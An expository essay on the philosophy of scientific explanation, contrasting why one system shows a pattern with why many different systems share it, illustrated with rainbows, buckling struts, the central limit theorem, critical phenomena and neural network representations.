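# Explaining why a class of systems shares a behavior and explaining why one system behaves as it does

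## Two questions about one pattern

When a pattern recurs in nature, one can ask why a particular system shows it and why many systems that differ in their details all show it. The philosopher of physics Robert Batterman separated these two questions in the 1990s. Philosophers of science still dispute whether explanations of single systems, however many one collects, can together explain what the whole group has in common. The dispute developed around examples from physics, especially the behavior of fluids and magnets, but it now also applies to machine learning, where researchers report that artificial neural networks of different designs learn the same things.

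### The rainbow

*Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) opens with the rainbow. (RG stands for the renormalization group, a method in physics for averaging out small-scale detail.) The spacings and brightness of the bows are the same in every rainbow, although the raindrops vary in size and shape with temperature and wind. One can ask why a particular rainbow has the spacings it has, and a good answer might have to mention the drops in that shower. One can also ask how the spacings can be the same in all rainbows when the drops are not. Batterman holds that answering the first question for every rainbow arguably leaves the second unanswered.

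A ray of sunlight enters a drop, reflects once off the back and leaves. If the drop is a sphere of radius *a* and the ray strikes it at a distance *b* from the central axis, the ray meets the surface at an angle *i* with sin *i* = *b*/*a*. It bends inside the water to an angle *r* with sin *r* = (sin *i*)/*n*, where *n* ≈ 1.33 is the refractive index of water, and comes back out at an angle of 4*r* − 2*i* to the line along which it arrived. This angle is zero for a ray through the center, rises to a maximum of about 42 degrees as *b* grows, and then falls. Near the maximum, many neighboring rays leave in almost the same direction, so an observer sees a bright arc there. Since *n* differs slightly from color to color, the arc spreads into a band; Physics Forums' *Exploration into the Physics of Rainbows* puts the strongest light between 40.89 and 42 degrees. Light that reflects twice inside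 the drop forms a second, outer bow at 51 degrees with its colors reversed, and ThatsMaths' *The Spectrum of the Rainbow and the Benefits of Blue Sky Research* (2026) notes the dark band between the two.

This calculation depends on the radius *a* only through the ratio *b*/*a*, and sunlight strikes every drop at all ratios from 0 to 1. Large and small drops therefore send their light to the same angle.

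Taken literally, though, Batterman's statement that the spacings are always the same is too strong. Just inside the main bow one can often see faint pink and green arcs, the supernumerary bows, caused by light waves reinforcing and cancelling each other. Their spacing varies with the size of the drops, according to The Irish Times' *The physics of rainbows* (2026). Large drops also flatten as they fall, so the calculation for spheres is only approximate for them. Physics World's *Deconstructing rainbows* adds that in a natural shower the width of the Sun's disc and the mix of drop sizes blur most of the fine structure that the more exact theories predict. Because drop size strongly affects the fine arcs but is irrelevant to the angle of the main bow, anyone asking why all rainbows are alike has to specify in which respect.

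### Batterman's formulation

Batterman distinguished two types of why-question in "Explanatory Instability" (1992). Type (i) questions are about why a given instance of a pattern occurred, and type (ii) questions are about why, in general, one should expect patterns of that type. He returned to the distinction in 2002, in the book *The Devil in the Details* and the article "Asymptotics and the Role of Minimal Models".

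Hooker, in a review of *The Devil in the Details*, complains that Batterman's phrase about explaining an instance of universality could mean explaining the detailed motion of one system or explaining one case of a general law. Hooker thinks Batterman evidently meant the second. The review's example is a pendulum making small swings, whose frequency depends only on the length of its arm and on gravity. One can explain the path that a particular brass bob took this morning, or why brass, lead and wooden bobs on equal arms all swing at the same frequency.

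Batterman's later wordings put more emphasis on the differences between systems. Batterman (2017), in *Autonomy of Theories*, asks how systems that are radically distinct at small scales can behave identically, or nearly so, at large ones. The book *A Middle Way* (2021) asks a similar question, labeled AUT for "autonomy", which Woodward (2023) discusses at length in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*. AUT is slightly narrower than the type (ii) question of 2002, which also covers a pattern that recurs in a single system. AUT concerns systems that differ from each other, as do claims about neural networks of different designs. The two questions can be called the *one-system question*, why this particular system shows the pattern, and the *class question*, why systems that differ in their details all show it. Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, distinguishes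 three questions instead of two.

Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the *explanandum* and whatever explains it the *explanans*. Hempel and Oppenheim, in *The Logic of Explanation*, count answering "why?", and not only "what?", among the foremost aims of science. Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. On that view, nobody can judge an explanans before knowing which question it should answer. The angle of this rainbow and the agreement among rainbows are different explananda, and a complete account of this rainbow's angle may contain nothing about other rainbows.

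### The buckling strut

A second example comes from engineering. A strut is a slender bar that carries a load along its length, like the leg of a table. Under a light load it stays straight. At a certain critical load the straight shape becomes unstable, and if the load stays on, the strut bows out sideways and collapses, as Princeton University's *Buckling Instability* describes. The critical load, which Leonhard Euler worked out in the eighteenth century, is

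P = π²EI/L²

for a strut whose ends can turn freely but cannot move sideways. Here *L* is the length, and *I* is a measure of how widely the cross-section spreads its material around the axis of bending. The material enters only through its stiffness *E*, the ratio of the stress on a piece of it to the fraction by which the piece stretches.

MechRef's *Solid Mechanics Reference* outlines the derivation. Suppose that the strut has already bowed a little, by a distance *y* at the point *x* along its length. The load now acts off-center and bends the strut with a moment M = −Py. An elastic strut resists in proportion to its curvature, so M = EIy″. Together these give

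y″ + (P/EI)y = 0,

with the solution y = A sin *px* + B cos *px*, where p² = P/EI. The ends stay in place, so *y* must be zero at both of them. At x = 0 this removes the cosine. At x = L it requires A sin *pL* = 0, and under a small load the only way to satisfy that is A = 0, a straight strut. A bowed shape first becomes possible when *pL* reaches π, which is to say when P = π²EI/L².

A steel strut two meters long with a square cross-section, 20 millimeters on each side, buckles at roughly 6,600 newtons, the weight of some 670 kilograms. A wooden strut of the same dimensions buckles at roughly 330 newtons, the weight of 34 kilograms. *E* is about 200 gigapascals for the steel and about 10 gigapascals for the wood along the grain. The same formula gives both loads, although they differ twentyfold.

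Suppose the steel strut has just collapsed in a testing machine, and someone asks why. McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, discusses this example of Batterman's and notes that the question is ambiguous. The person may want the causal details of this event, or may want to know why struts in general buckle at some critical load. If the question is about this one strut, the answer is its length, cross-section and stiffness, together with the load the machine had reached. One could add a slight initial bend to explain which way the strut buckled, or trace its stiffness of 200 gigapascals to the bonds between iron atoms. The answer for the wooden strut has the same form, except that its stiffness comes from cellulose in the walls of plant cells.

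The class question is why steel and wood obey one formula. Steel is a mass of small metal crystals and wood is a bundle of hollow cells, yet the only difference between the materials that matters for buckling is one number, *E*. Euler's derivation answers part of the question. It holds for any value of *E*, so two struts with the same *E*, *I* and *L* must buckle at the same load, whatever their material, provided that both resist bending according to M = EIy″. It does not explain why steel and wood both resist bending in that way. Glasgow Caledonian University lists three assumptions behind Euler's theory: the strut starts out straight, the load acts purely along its axis, and the material is homogeneous. But neither steel nor wood is homogeneous at the scale of its crystals or cells. The derivation therefore assumes that small-scale structure does not matter, which is what an answer to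 the class question must explain. *Multiscale Modeling*, a philosophical chapter on such equations, describes the same puzzle: engineers build successfully with beam-bending equations that treat steel as a continuous blob without atoms.

A full answer would have to show that, in a strut much larger than its crystals or cells, rearranging the small-scale structure alters the buckling load only by altering *E*. A derivation showing that a given difference between systems does not affect the behavior they share is an *irrelevance demonstration*. The rainbow calculation contains a small one, since the drop's radius cancels. It also gives the angle of about 42 degrees for any one drop, so the two questions do not always need separate calculations. The value of the angle answers the question about a single drop, and the absence of the radius from the result answers the question about why drops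 of different sizes share that angle.

Rodriguez (2021) shows in *Idealizations and Analogies* how easy it is to mistake an answer to the one-system question for an answer to the class question. The article's example comes from phase transitions, but the same reasoning applies to struts. One can argue that a particular bar buckles at π²EI/L² because it is a slender elastic strut and all slender elastic struts buckle at that load. This is an acceptable explanation of the one bar, but it uses the general statement about all struts as a premise, so it cannot also explain why that statement is true.

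### Universality

Physicists call this sort of agreement *universality*, meaning that systems with different small-scale details share the same large-scale behavior. The word has an older, looser use, as in "universal gravitation", for a law that applies to everything of a certain kind. According to Rodriguez, it became a technical term only in the early 1970s, for a specific discovery about phase transitions, and physicists then extended it to other cases by analogy. Batterman uses it broadly enough to include rainbows.

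A *universality class* is a set of systems that share a large-scale behavior because the details that distinguish them do not affect it. Systems that behave alike by coincidence, or for unrelated reasons, do not form a universality class. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) apply the same idea to certain highly simplified models. They argue that such a model explains because of a story about why the distinguishing details are irrelevant.

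Woodward stresses that large-scale behavior is independent of small-scale detail only to a degree, and only relative to a particular set of facts to be explained. The supernumerary bows are one example. Struts are another, because a short, thick steel bar yields before it can buckle, so Euler's formula doesn't give the load at which it fails.

### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through a series of layers to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the animal in it. Its *architecture* is how many layers it has, how they connect and what operation each performs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should draw on the others. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in these operations, and a large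 network has billions of them.

*Training* sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on many examples, measuring the error in its outputs and changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights usually start from random values. The *seed* is a number that determines these values and the other random choices in the run, such as the order of the examples. Two runs with the same architecture and data but different seeds generally end with different weights. A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity with which a network encodes an input. For a photograph, it might be the list of several hundred numbers that a middle layer produces.

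Both of Batterman's questions also apply to trained networks. Suppose that one network encodes photographs of wolves and of huskies in nearly the same way. To explain why this network does so, one would cite facts about it, perhaps its weights or the photographs in its training data. Now suppose that networks with other architectures and seeds do the same. The class question is why differences in architecture and seed, like the earlier differences between steel and wood, leave the encoding unchanged. As with the rainbow, one has to say in what respect the encodings agree, since two lists of numbers can match in their broad arrangement and differ in every entry.

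A *cross-architecture claim* is a claim that trained networks of different architectures share some property. Even a well-supported claim of this kind may only describe a pattern, like the observation that all rainbows have the same spacings. It may also come with an explanation of why the pattern holds in one of the networks, or in all of them. When researchers report that differently built networks learn the same thing, have they explained why one network learns it, why they all do, or neither?

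## Why explaining every member may not explain the class

Batterman doubts that explaining each member of a class separately explains why they all behave alike, because the separate explanations need not include a reason for the similarity. Other philosophers reply that nothing is left to explain once every member has been explained, or that anyone who wants more simply prefers more general explanations.

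### Three things to explain

Franklin distinguishes the questions with an example from the physics of fluids and magnets. A fluid has a critical point, a temperature and pressure beyond which its liquid and vapor are no longer distinct. As the fluid warms toward this point, the difference in density between liquid and vapor shrinks to zero. A number called a *critical exponent* describes how it shrinks. Chemically unrelated fluids have the same exponents, and so do certain magnets as they lose their magnetization. Franklin considers five such systems, A to E, and lists three things to be explained, with the kind of explanation that would suit each.

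| | Explanandum | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | A has certain exponents, and B has the same ones, and so on up to E | A separate derivation for each system, starting from the formula for its energy |
| Common | A to E behave alike, or the differences between them do not affect their behavior | Features that A to E share, with a demonstration that these are sufficient for the behavior, or else a demonstration that the differences are irrelevant |
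| Abstract | Such likeness is generic | Paths through an abstract space of descriptions converge |

The specific explanandum is the one-system question asked about each of A to E, and the common explanandum is the class question. The abstract explanandum concerns no particular systems. Its explanation comes from the renormalization group, in which repeated averaging moves a system's description along a path. Franklin objects that converging paths explain nothing about A to E until someone shows that the paths represent those systems. Similarly, "communities tend to share customs" would explain little if nobody could show, even in principle, that any actual community shares its customs.

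To show why separate explanations may not be enough, Franklin describes a traveller who goes from house to house in a foreign country. In every family, the youngest child sleeps in a bed that slopes down toward the head. One family says their boy is short and will grow taller this way. Another says more blood will reach their girl's head and make her more intelligent. In a third house, the slope keeps the child's head cool, and in a fourth, it is the only way to stop the smell of dinner from waking the child. The traveller now has a reason for each bed, but Franklin expects her to be dissatisfied because nobody has told her why all the families do the same odd thing.

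The two questions also call for different "what if" tests. Franklin adopts Woodward's view that an explanation shows how the thing being explained would change if other things were different. To explain why A behaves as it does, one looks for changes that would stop that behavior, whereas to explain why the class shares it, one looks for changes that would make A and the others no longer behave alike.

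Explaining the angle of each rainbow may not explain why all rainbows have the same angle. If water had a refractive index of 1.5 instead of 1.33, the calculation for a spherical drop would put the main bow at about 23 degrees instead of 42, but all rainbows would still have the same angle. If some showers were salty, the angle would vary between showers, because salt raises the refractive index. A bow in sea spray is about a degree smaller than one in rain. The value of the refractive index helps explain why a rainbow appears at 42 degrees, but rainbows share that angle only if the value is the same in every shower.

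### The argument from a list

One can set out the argument that a list of one-system explanations leaves the class question open as follows:

1. Each system has an explanation that derives its behavior from its own details.
2. These details differ from one system to the next.
3. An answer to the class question must include a reason why the systems behave alike despite these differences.
4. The explanation of A refers only to A. It contains no comparison with B, and it need not show what A would have done if its details had been different.
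5. Writing all the explanations on one page adds no such reason.

The page may therefore contain a full explanation of every system without explaining why the systems behave alike. It does *entail* that they behave alike, since it shows that A and B have the same exponent.

Step 4 is weaker for some explanations than for others. The radius cancels in the raindrop calculation, so every entry in a list of such calculations would answer the question about drop size. The argument works best when each explanation uses the details of one system and produces only a result.

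The physicist Michael Fisher described a case like this in a 1983 paper, which Batterman quotes. Critical exponents seem to depend only on the number of dimensions in which a system extends and on a certain symmetry. Fisher imagined a computer large enough to solve Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for such systems. Even if the solutions showed this dependence, Fisher wrote, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case". The theorist's job is to explain why the exponent depends only on these two factors, and under what conditions.

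Fisher asserts this without much argument, but a reason is easy to find. Laboratory measurements already show that the exponents of different fluids agree. The computer would reproduce this agreement, which is what needed explaining. One could also use the computer to vary the forces between atoms in small steps and watch the exponent stay the same. That would be better evidence that the forces are irrelevant, but one would still want to know why.

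AUT is Batterman's question, in his book *A Middle Way*, about how such different systems can behave alike. Franklin and Robertson (2022), in a review also titled *A Middle Way*, agree with him that this question remains even after someone has derived the large-scale behavior from the atoms. They mention pain as another example. Suppose pain is the firing of one type of nerve fiber in humans and of another type in octopuses. Both identifications could be correct without explaining what the two pains have in common.

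### Whether anything is left over

In Part IX of David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (reproduced by Hume Texts Online), the character Cleanthes gives a well-known argument that explaining every member of a collection leaves nothing about the collection unexplained. He is answering an argument for the existence of God, which holds that the whole chain of causes and effects needs a cause in addition to the causes of its links. He says that joining parts into a whole, like joining counties into a kingdom, is an arbitrary act of the mind, and that if someone had shown you the cause of each of twenty particles of matter, it would be unreasonable to then ask for the cause of the whole twenty.

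Philosophers of religion later turned this into the "Hume-Edwards Principle", the claim that explaining every member of a collection explains the collection. The principle is much disputed, and *Against the Cosmological Argument* says it misrepresents Hume's text in two ways.

Cleanthes has a good reply to the question of why the collection exists. Twenty particles exist if each of them does, so whatever explains the existence of each explains the existence of all. But the class question is about why the members are alike. Suppose the particles are specks of dust, all drifting east. Each speck owes its motion to the air molecules that have struck it. Someone with a record of every impact could still reasonably ask why all the specks are drifting the same way. The answer is that a wind is blowing. The wind is just the motion of the molecules, so the record contains this information, but one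 has to compare the entries to find it.

The next speech in the *Dialogues* has an example that fits the class question better. Philo, another character, observes that the digits of a multiple of 9 always add up to 9 or to a smaller multiple of 9. The digits of 18, 27 and 36 each add up to 9, and those of 369 add up to 18. Philo says that a superficial observer might put this down to chance or design, but a skilled algebraist can prove that it must always happen.

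The proof is short. The number 369 is 3 × 100 + 6 × 10 + 9. Subtracting the sum of its digits leaves 3 × 99 + 6 × 9, which is a multiple of 9. The same works for any number, because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are each one more than a multiple of 9. A number and its digit sum therefore differ by a multiple of 9, so if one is a multiple of 9, the other is too.

Someone who added up the digits of each of the first thousand multiples of nine would have a correct account of every sum but wouldn't know why the pattern holds. The proof gives the reason and also shows that the pattern depends on counting in tens. In base eight, eighteen is 22, and its digits add up to 4. Arithmetic has no causes, so Philo's example doesn't show that every similarity in nature has a single reason behind it.

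### Whether generality is a matter of taste

Elliott Sober raises a different objection in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999). He accepts that some explanations are more general than others, but denies that this makes them objectively better. The argument he criticizes starts from the premise that many different physical arrangements can have, or "realize", the same higher-level property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the standard example. From this premise, Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor concluded that physics cannot replace the explanations of higher-level sciences such as psychology.

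Putnam illustrated this with a wooden board with two holes, a round one that is one inch across and a square one that is one inch on each side. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. The obvious geometrical explanation is that the diagonal of the peg's face, about 1.33 inches, is too long for the round hole. Putnam thought that a description of every molecule in the peg and the board would be either no explanation or a terrible one, because it would hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

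Sober replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. Saying that the peg fits because it is green would be a mistake, since its color has no effect on the fit. But the molecules do have an effect, so it is not a mistake to want to hear about them. Sober draws a comparison with the search for the carcinogens in cigarette smoke. If different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, it does not follow that the chemistry is irrelevant to why smokers get cancer.

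Sober then imagines two systems of pegs and boards. The geometrical explanation is unified because it traces similar effects to similar causes. A molecular explanation would almost inevitably describe the two systems as different, and so would be disunified. Sober sees no objective reason to prefer either explanation, even for explaining why the two systems behave similarly. Science has room for "lumpers and splitters", and many scientists would rather learn how different causes lead to the same effect.

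This is persuasive as long as the explanations are of the same fact. Clarke (2015), in *The explanatory virtue of abstracting away from idiosyncratic and messy detail*, makes a related distinction using mescaline, a drug that causes hallucinations above a certain dose. It is trivial that a generalization about all mammals can help explain the hallucinations of both a woman called Eve and a rhesus monkey called Mojo, while one about humans can help explain only Eve's. A more controversial claim is that the broader generalization gives a better understanding of *Eve's* hallucinations because it also covers Mojo. Sober could consistently accept the trivial claim and call the controversial one a matter of taste.

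The argument from a list does not need the controversial claim, because a generalization can cover many systems without explaining why they share a behavior. In Clarke's example, the threshold dose depends on species, sex and body mass, so the generalization about mammals is in effect a large table. If Eve and Mojo had the same threshold, the table would show that but not explain why.

Woodward's notion of *conditional irrelevance* helps to identify what the geometrical explanation of the pegs has besides breadth. In *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, small-scale details are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if changing them can affect it, but not when certain large-scale quantities are held fixed. Rearranging a peg's molecules can make it bigger or softer, so that it may not fit, but a rearrangement that preserves its size, shape and rigidity makes no difference. The green paint is irrelevant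 even when nothing is held fixed, so the notion also captures Sober's distinction between the color and the molecules.

The molecules are conditionally irrelevant, and this is a fact about pegs that does not depend on what anyone prefers to hear. Someone could know the complete molecular story of two pegs without knowing this fact. It explains why the difference between their materials does not matter, so it is part of the answer to why pegs of different materials behave alike. Sober is still right that a person may legitimately want more detail about either peg.

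### Coincidence

Sober also has a more direct argument that the list is enough, which is to derive the general law from it. Suppose that anything with property P comes to have property Q. Let A₁ to Aₙ be all the physical arrangements that realize P, and B₁ to Bₙ all those that realize Q. The derivation is then:

- If something has Aᵢ, it comes to have Bᵢ (for each *i* from 1 to *n*).
- Something has P if and only if it has one of A₁ to Aₙ.
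- Something has Q if and only if it has one of B₁ to Bₙ.
- Therefore, if something has P, it comes to have Q.

The conclusion follows, and Sober reports that it seems less mysterious when he thinks through the derivation. Fodor had objected that a statement joining many cases with "or" cannot be a law. Sober points out that the law that water boils above 100 °C, at a given pressure, also covers many cases, such as 101 °C and 102 °C. One could answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while A₁ to Aₙ may lead to Q in quite different ways. Sober accepts this difference but does not see why it would prevent a statement about A₁ to Aₙ from being a law.

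This difference is crucial for the class question. The traveller could write down a derivation of the same form. Families who want taller children slope the bed, families who want more intelligent children slope the bed, and so on for each reason she heard. Every family has one of these reasons, so every family slopes the bed. The derivation is valid, but it doesn't make the custom any less odd. Franklin and Robertson make this objection to Sober, arguing that such an account leaves it "a pure coincidence" that such different systems behave the same way.

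We may not even be able to tell from the list whether a likeness is a coincidence. By Euler's formula, a wooden strut with the same cross-section as the two-meter steel one buckles at the same load if it is only about 45 centimeters long. The match could be a coincidence, if someone pulled both struts out of a scrap heap, or it could be deliberate, if an engineer cut the wooden strut to match the steel one. Each strut's buckling load has the same explanation in both cases, in terms of its stiffness, cross-section and length.

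A follower of Hume could reply that these explanations are incomplete because they don't explain why the wooden strut is 45 centimeters long. Explaining that would involve mentioning the engineer and the steel strut. The reply is correct, and a list of complete histories would contain the answer. But the explanation of one member would then refer to another, contrary to step 4 of the argument. Similarly, if a single carpenter had made all the sloping beds, the full history of every bed would include that carpenter, and the traveller would have her answer once she noticed that it was the same carpenter each time.

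The possibility of coincidence also limits what the argument can establish. If each family adopted the custom independently, the traveller has already heard everything relevant, and the right answer to her question is that there is no common reason. Franklin notes that a merely coincidental likeness cannot have a non-trivial common explanation, though there can be interesting explanations for each system. Nobody can therefore assume in advance that a behavior shared by a class has a common explanation.

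Some of the traveller's dissatisfaction may come from doubting what the families told her. Suppose that one family in a hundred would slope a bed for reasons of its own. The chance that four unrelated families would all do so is one in a hundred million, so she has good grounds to suspect a common source. This is compatible with Sober's view that a theory's unity can be a reason to believe it. When a unified and a disunified theory fit the data about equally well, we can often expect the unified one to predict better. Sober's claim about taste applies only to someone who already believes both explanations. The traveller's suspicion is a good reason to look for a common explanation, but she still has to find it.

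If she finds one, the same question can come up again. Physicists explain the agreement between fluids and magnets partly by pointing out that, near its critical point, each looks much the same at every magnification. Different forces produce this self-similarity in fluids and in magnets, so one can ask why both have it. Franklin and Robertson answer that every explanation has to start somewhere, and that self-similarity, which any fractal has, is so general that finding it in both is not much of a coincidence. Whether citing a shared feature is ever enough is a separate dispute.

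### What a class question must specify

"Why do these systems behave alike?" is not yet a definite question. One has to say which behavior, to what precision, and over what variation. Let B(s) be the measured value of some behavior in a system *s*. Let R be the range of systems in question, and let δ be the largest difference that still counts as agreement. The explanandum of a class question is then

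|B(s) − B(s′)| ≤ δ for every *s* and *s*′ in R.

In a one-system question, the only thing to explain is that B(s) has a certain value for one particular *s*. Changing B, δ or R produces a different class question, which sometimes has no answer because the systems do not agree.

Which details matter depends on the behavior being explained. Water and carbon dioxide have the same critical exponent, but water reaches its critical point at 647 kelvin and carbon dioxide at about 304, as Batterman notes. Similarly, equal numbers of helium and nitrogen molecules, in equal volumes at room temperature, exert almost the same pressure, but warming the nitrogen by one degree takes about five-thirds as much heat as warming the helium. This is mostly because a nitrogen molecule has two atoms and can store energy by rotating, which a single helium atom cannot. That difference is irrelevant to the pressure.

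Whether systems share a behavior can depend on how precisely we measure it. At atmospheric pressure, helium and nitrogen follow the same gas law to within about a tenth of a percent. If that counts as agreement, we can ask why the kind of molecule makes no difference. But measurements to one part in ten thousand show that it does, because the two gases differ in how much space their molecules take up and how strongly those molecules attract each other. The same issue arises with critical exponents. A table that Batterman takes from the physicist Leo Kadanoff's 1971 work gives an exponent of 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, and 0.315 for a standard model of a magnet. Batterman treats these as equal within experimental error. If the gap had turned out to be real, there would have been no exact agreement to explain.

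An average can also hide differences within a class. Sober considers a case in which cigarettes contain one of two carcinogens. If equal numbers of smokers inhale each one, and 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other get lung cancer, the rate for all smokers is 15 percent, which is not the rate in either group. One can ask why both carcinogens cause cancer, but not why they cause it equally often, because their rates differ.

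A question about why different cases share a behavior depends on what varies between them. Suppose a marble rolls around in a bowl and comes to rest at the bottom. One could ask why it ends up there wherever it is released, which is a question about starting conditions. It does so because the surface slopes down to the lowest point from every side and friction gradually uses up the marble's energy. One could also ask why glass and steel marbles come to rest in the same place, which is a question about composition. They do so because a marble's energy is lowest where its height is lowest, however heavy it is. Finally, one could ask why a marble in a bowl and a swinging pendulum both end up at their lowest points, which is a question about kinds of system.

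These questions can have different answers even for the same bowl. With a strong enough magnet under one side, a steel marble will come to rest near the magnet wherever it starts, while a glass marble will still come to rest at the bottom. Each marble's starting point remains irrelevant, but composition now matters. Explaining why starting points are irrelevant therefore does not show that composition is irrelevant too. Varying a neural network's seed is likewise different from varying its architecture.

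Clarke similarly distinguishes the individuals a generalization covers from the states it covers. A generalization about mescaline could hold for every mammal, but only at doses between 0 and 1 milligram and between 5,000 and 5,001 milligrams. It would cover both Eve and Mojo, but nobody could use it to work out what either would have done at a dose of 1,000 milligrams.

The range R is also usually larger than any list anyone has compiled. It may include raindrops that have not fallen yet and materials that nobody has made. Sober regards such gaps as irrelevant if they only reflect what scientists don't yet know, since the question is what a completed science could explain in principle. But the difference matters to anyone working with an incomplete list, because explanations of five systems do not entail that a sixth will behave the same way, whereas an irrelevance demonstration that covers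 the whole range does.

Batterman's question about heterogeneous systems leaves B, δ and R open, so it is a family of questions. Thalos, in *A Middle Way*, another review of the book, calls it an excellent question and complains that Batterman never gives it a general answer. Thalos answers that systems with different small-scale details behave alike when their degrees of freedom, the independent quantities that specify their state, become fewer. Struts seem to fit this, since each has an enormous number of atoms but its buckling load depends on only three numbers. But steel and wood could both have lost most of their degrees of freedom and kept different ones, and then they would not obey the same formula. An explanation for each class must therefore also show why the same few quantities remain in all its members.

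## How physics shows that details do not matter

Physicists can show that details do not matter for some classes of systems by repeatedly averaging out small-scale detail and tracking which quantities remain. The full calculation for fluids and magnets is long, but the central limit theorem from probability theory has the same structure and is short enough to work through by hand.

### The central limit theorem

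Take a quantity that varies at random, such as the length of a call to a help desk, and subtract its average from every value so that the new average is zero. Add two independent copies of this centered quantity and divide the sum by √2. Then repeat the addition and division with independent copies of the result. After ten rounds, the result combines 2¹⁰, or 1,024, calls. As the rounds continue, its distribution approaches a bell curve by the central limit theorem, almost regardless of the distribution of single calls.

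The reason is easiest to see from the *cumulants*, a series of numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, and the second is the variance, which measures spread. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are compared with those of a bell curve. The cumulants of independent quantities add, so the sum of two copies has twice the *k*-th cumulant of one. Dividing a quantity by √2 divides its *k*-th cumulant by (√2)^k. One round therefore multiplies the *k*-th cumulant by

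2 × (1/√2)^k = 2^(1 − k/2).

Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, state this rule and train small neural networks to carry out the averaging step. Each step multiplies the mean by √2, so the mean has to be subtracted at the start. The step leaves the variance unchanged, multiplies the third cumulant by about 0.71 and the fourth by 0.5, and shrinks higher cumulants even more. A bell curve's cumulants beyond the second are all zero, so repeated steps gradually remove whatever distinguishes the starting distribution from a bell curve of the same variance.

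Statisticians usually report the third and fourth cumulants relative to the spread, as skewness and excess kurtosis. Ten rounds have the following effect on three very different distributions:

| Starting distribution | Skewness, before → after | Excess kurtosis, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (many short calls, a few long ones) | 2 → 0.0625 | 6 → 0.006 |
| Uniform (all lengths up to a limit equally likely) | 0 → 0 | −1.2 → −0.001 |
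| Fair coin (two equally likely values) | 0 → 0 | −2 → −0.002 |

The averaging step leaves a bell curve unchanged. A description that the step leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*, and all the descriptions that lead to it make up its *basin of attraction*. Jona-Lasinio's *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* presents the theorem in these terms, as a simple example of the renormalization group. The calculation is an irrelevance demonstration. It explains why a whole class of sums has the same shape even though the quantities summed are so different, and it shows that only the variance of the starting distribution still matters.

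Some distributions are outside the basin. Suppose someone points a laser at a very long wall at a random angle. The spot's position follows a *Cauchy distribution*, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. Adding two independent copies doubles the distribution's width without changing its shape. Dividing by √2 then leaves it √2 times as wide as before, so after ten rounds it is 32 times as wide and no closer to a bell curve. Dividing by 2 instead restores the original width, so the Cauchy distribution is itself a fixed point of that procedure. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues, 2010) shows that changing the divisor yields a family of fixed points, the Lévy stable laws.

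The theorem does not explain why one particular sum came out high. If calls last three minutes on average and follow the exponential distribution, 1,024 of them should take 3,072 minutes, give or take about 96. Suppose one day they take 3,300. Under the bell curve, a total this high comes up on about one day in a hundred. To explain why it came up on this day, we would have to look at the calls themselves. Perhaps an unusual number of them ran past ten minutes, and one caller stayed on the line for 25. These details would explain the total, although they are irrelevant to the shape of the distribution.

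### When the parts influence each other

The theorem requires the quantities to be independent, or nearly so. The atoms in a magnet are not independent, because each atom's magnetic direction, its *spin*, tends to line up with its neighbors' spins. At high temperatures this influence dies out over a short distance, so large blocks of atoms are practically independent of each other and the theorem still holds for them, but at lower temperatures it can fail.

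Jona-Lasinio works through a model in which this happens. Spins form pairs, pairs form groups of four, groups of four form groups of eight, and so on. At every level, the energy is lower if the spins in a group agree. Suppose that single spins have a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1, and let *s* be the strength of the interaction, relative to the temperature, as a fraction of its critical value. If one averages as before, dividing by √2 in each round, the variance no longer stays at 1 but settles at

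1/(1 − s).

This is 2 at half the critical strength, 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent. At the critical strength, the variance grows without limit. One then has to divide by a larger number in each round to get a stable result, and in some versions of the model the distribution is not a bell curve. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) likewise describes real systems near a critical point as needing a different way of grouping the variables and a different limit theorem.

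### The critical point, step by step

Physicists describe such a transition with an *order parameter*, a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and not on the other. In a fluid it is the density difference between liquid and vapor, and in a magnet it is the magnetization *M*. Let *t* be the distance below the critical temperature, as a fraction of that temperature. Close to the critical point, the order parameter follows a power law,

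M ∝ t^β,

where β is the critical exponent. If β is 1/3, coming eight times closer to the critical temperature halves the order parameter. Batterman reproduces a graph from 1945 in which E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids, each in units of its own critical values. All eight fall on one curve.

The *correlation length* is the distance over which fluctuations in one part of a system affect those in another. In a fluid, it is roughly the size of a typical droplet or bubble. It grows enormously near the critical point, where the fluid contains droplets inside bubbles inside larger droplets. These scatter light, so a clear fluid can turn milky. *Universality Reduced* (Franklin 2019) cites this effect as visible evidence that bubbles of all sizes are present.

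The simplest model of a magnet is the *Ising model*, a lattice of spins that each point up or down. Two neighboring spins have a lower energy if they agree. The formula that gives the energy of every possible arrangement is the model's *Hamiltonian*. Wu (2021), in *Explaining Universality*, breaks the averaging step into three operations:

1. Divide the lattice into blocks, for example squares of three by three spins, and replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the nine did.
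2. Shrink the picture by a factor of three, so that the new spins are as close together as the old ones were.
3. Find a Hamiltonian for the new spins that preserves the large-scale behavior of the original system.

A lattice of 81 spins becomes a lattice of 9. The new Hamiltonian contains different numbers from the old one and usually some new terms, such as an interaction between spins that are not immediate neighbors. Every possible Hamiltonian corresponds to a point in an abstract space with one dimension for each of these numbers. The averaging step moves each point to another, and repeating it traces a path. The paths together make up the *flow*.

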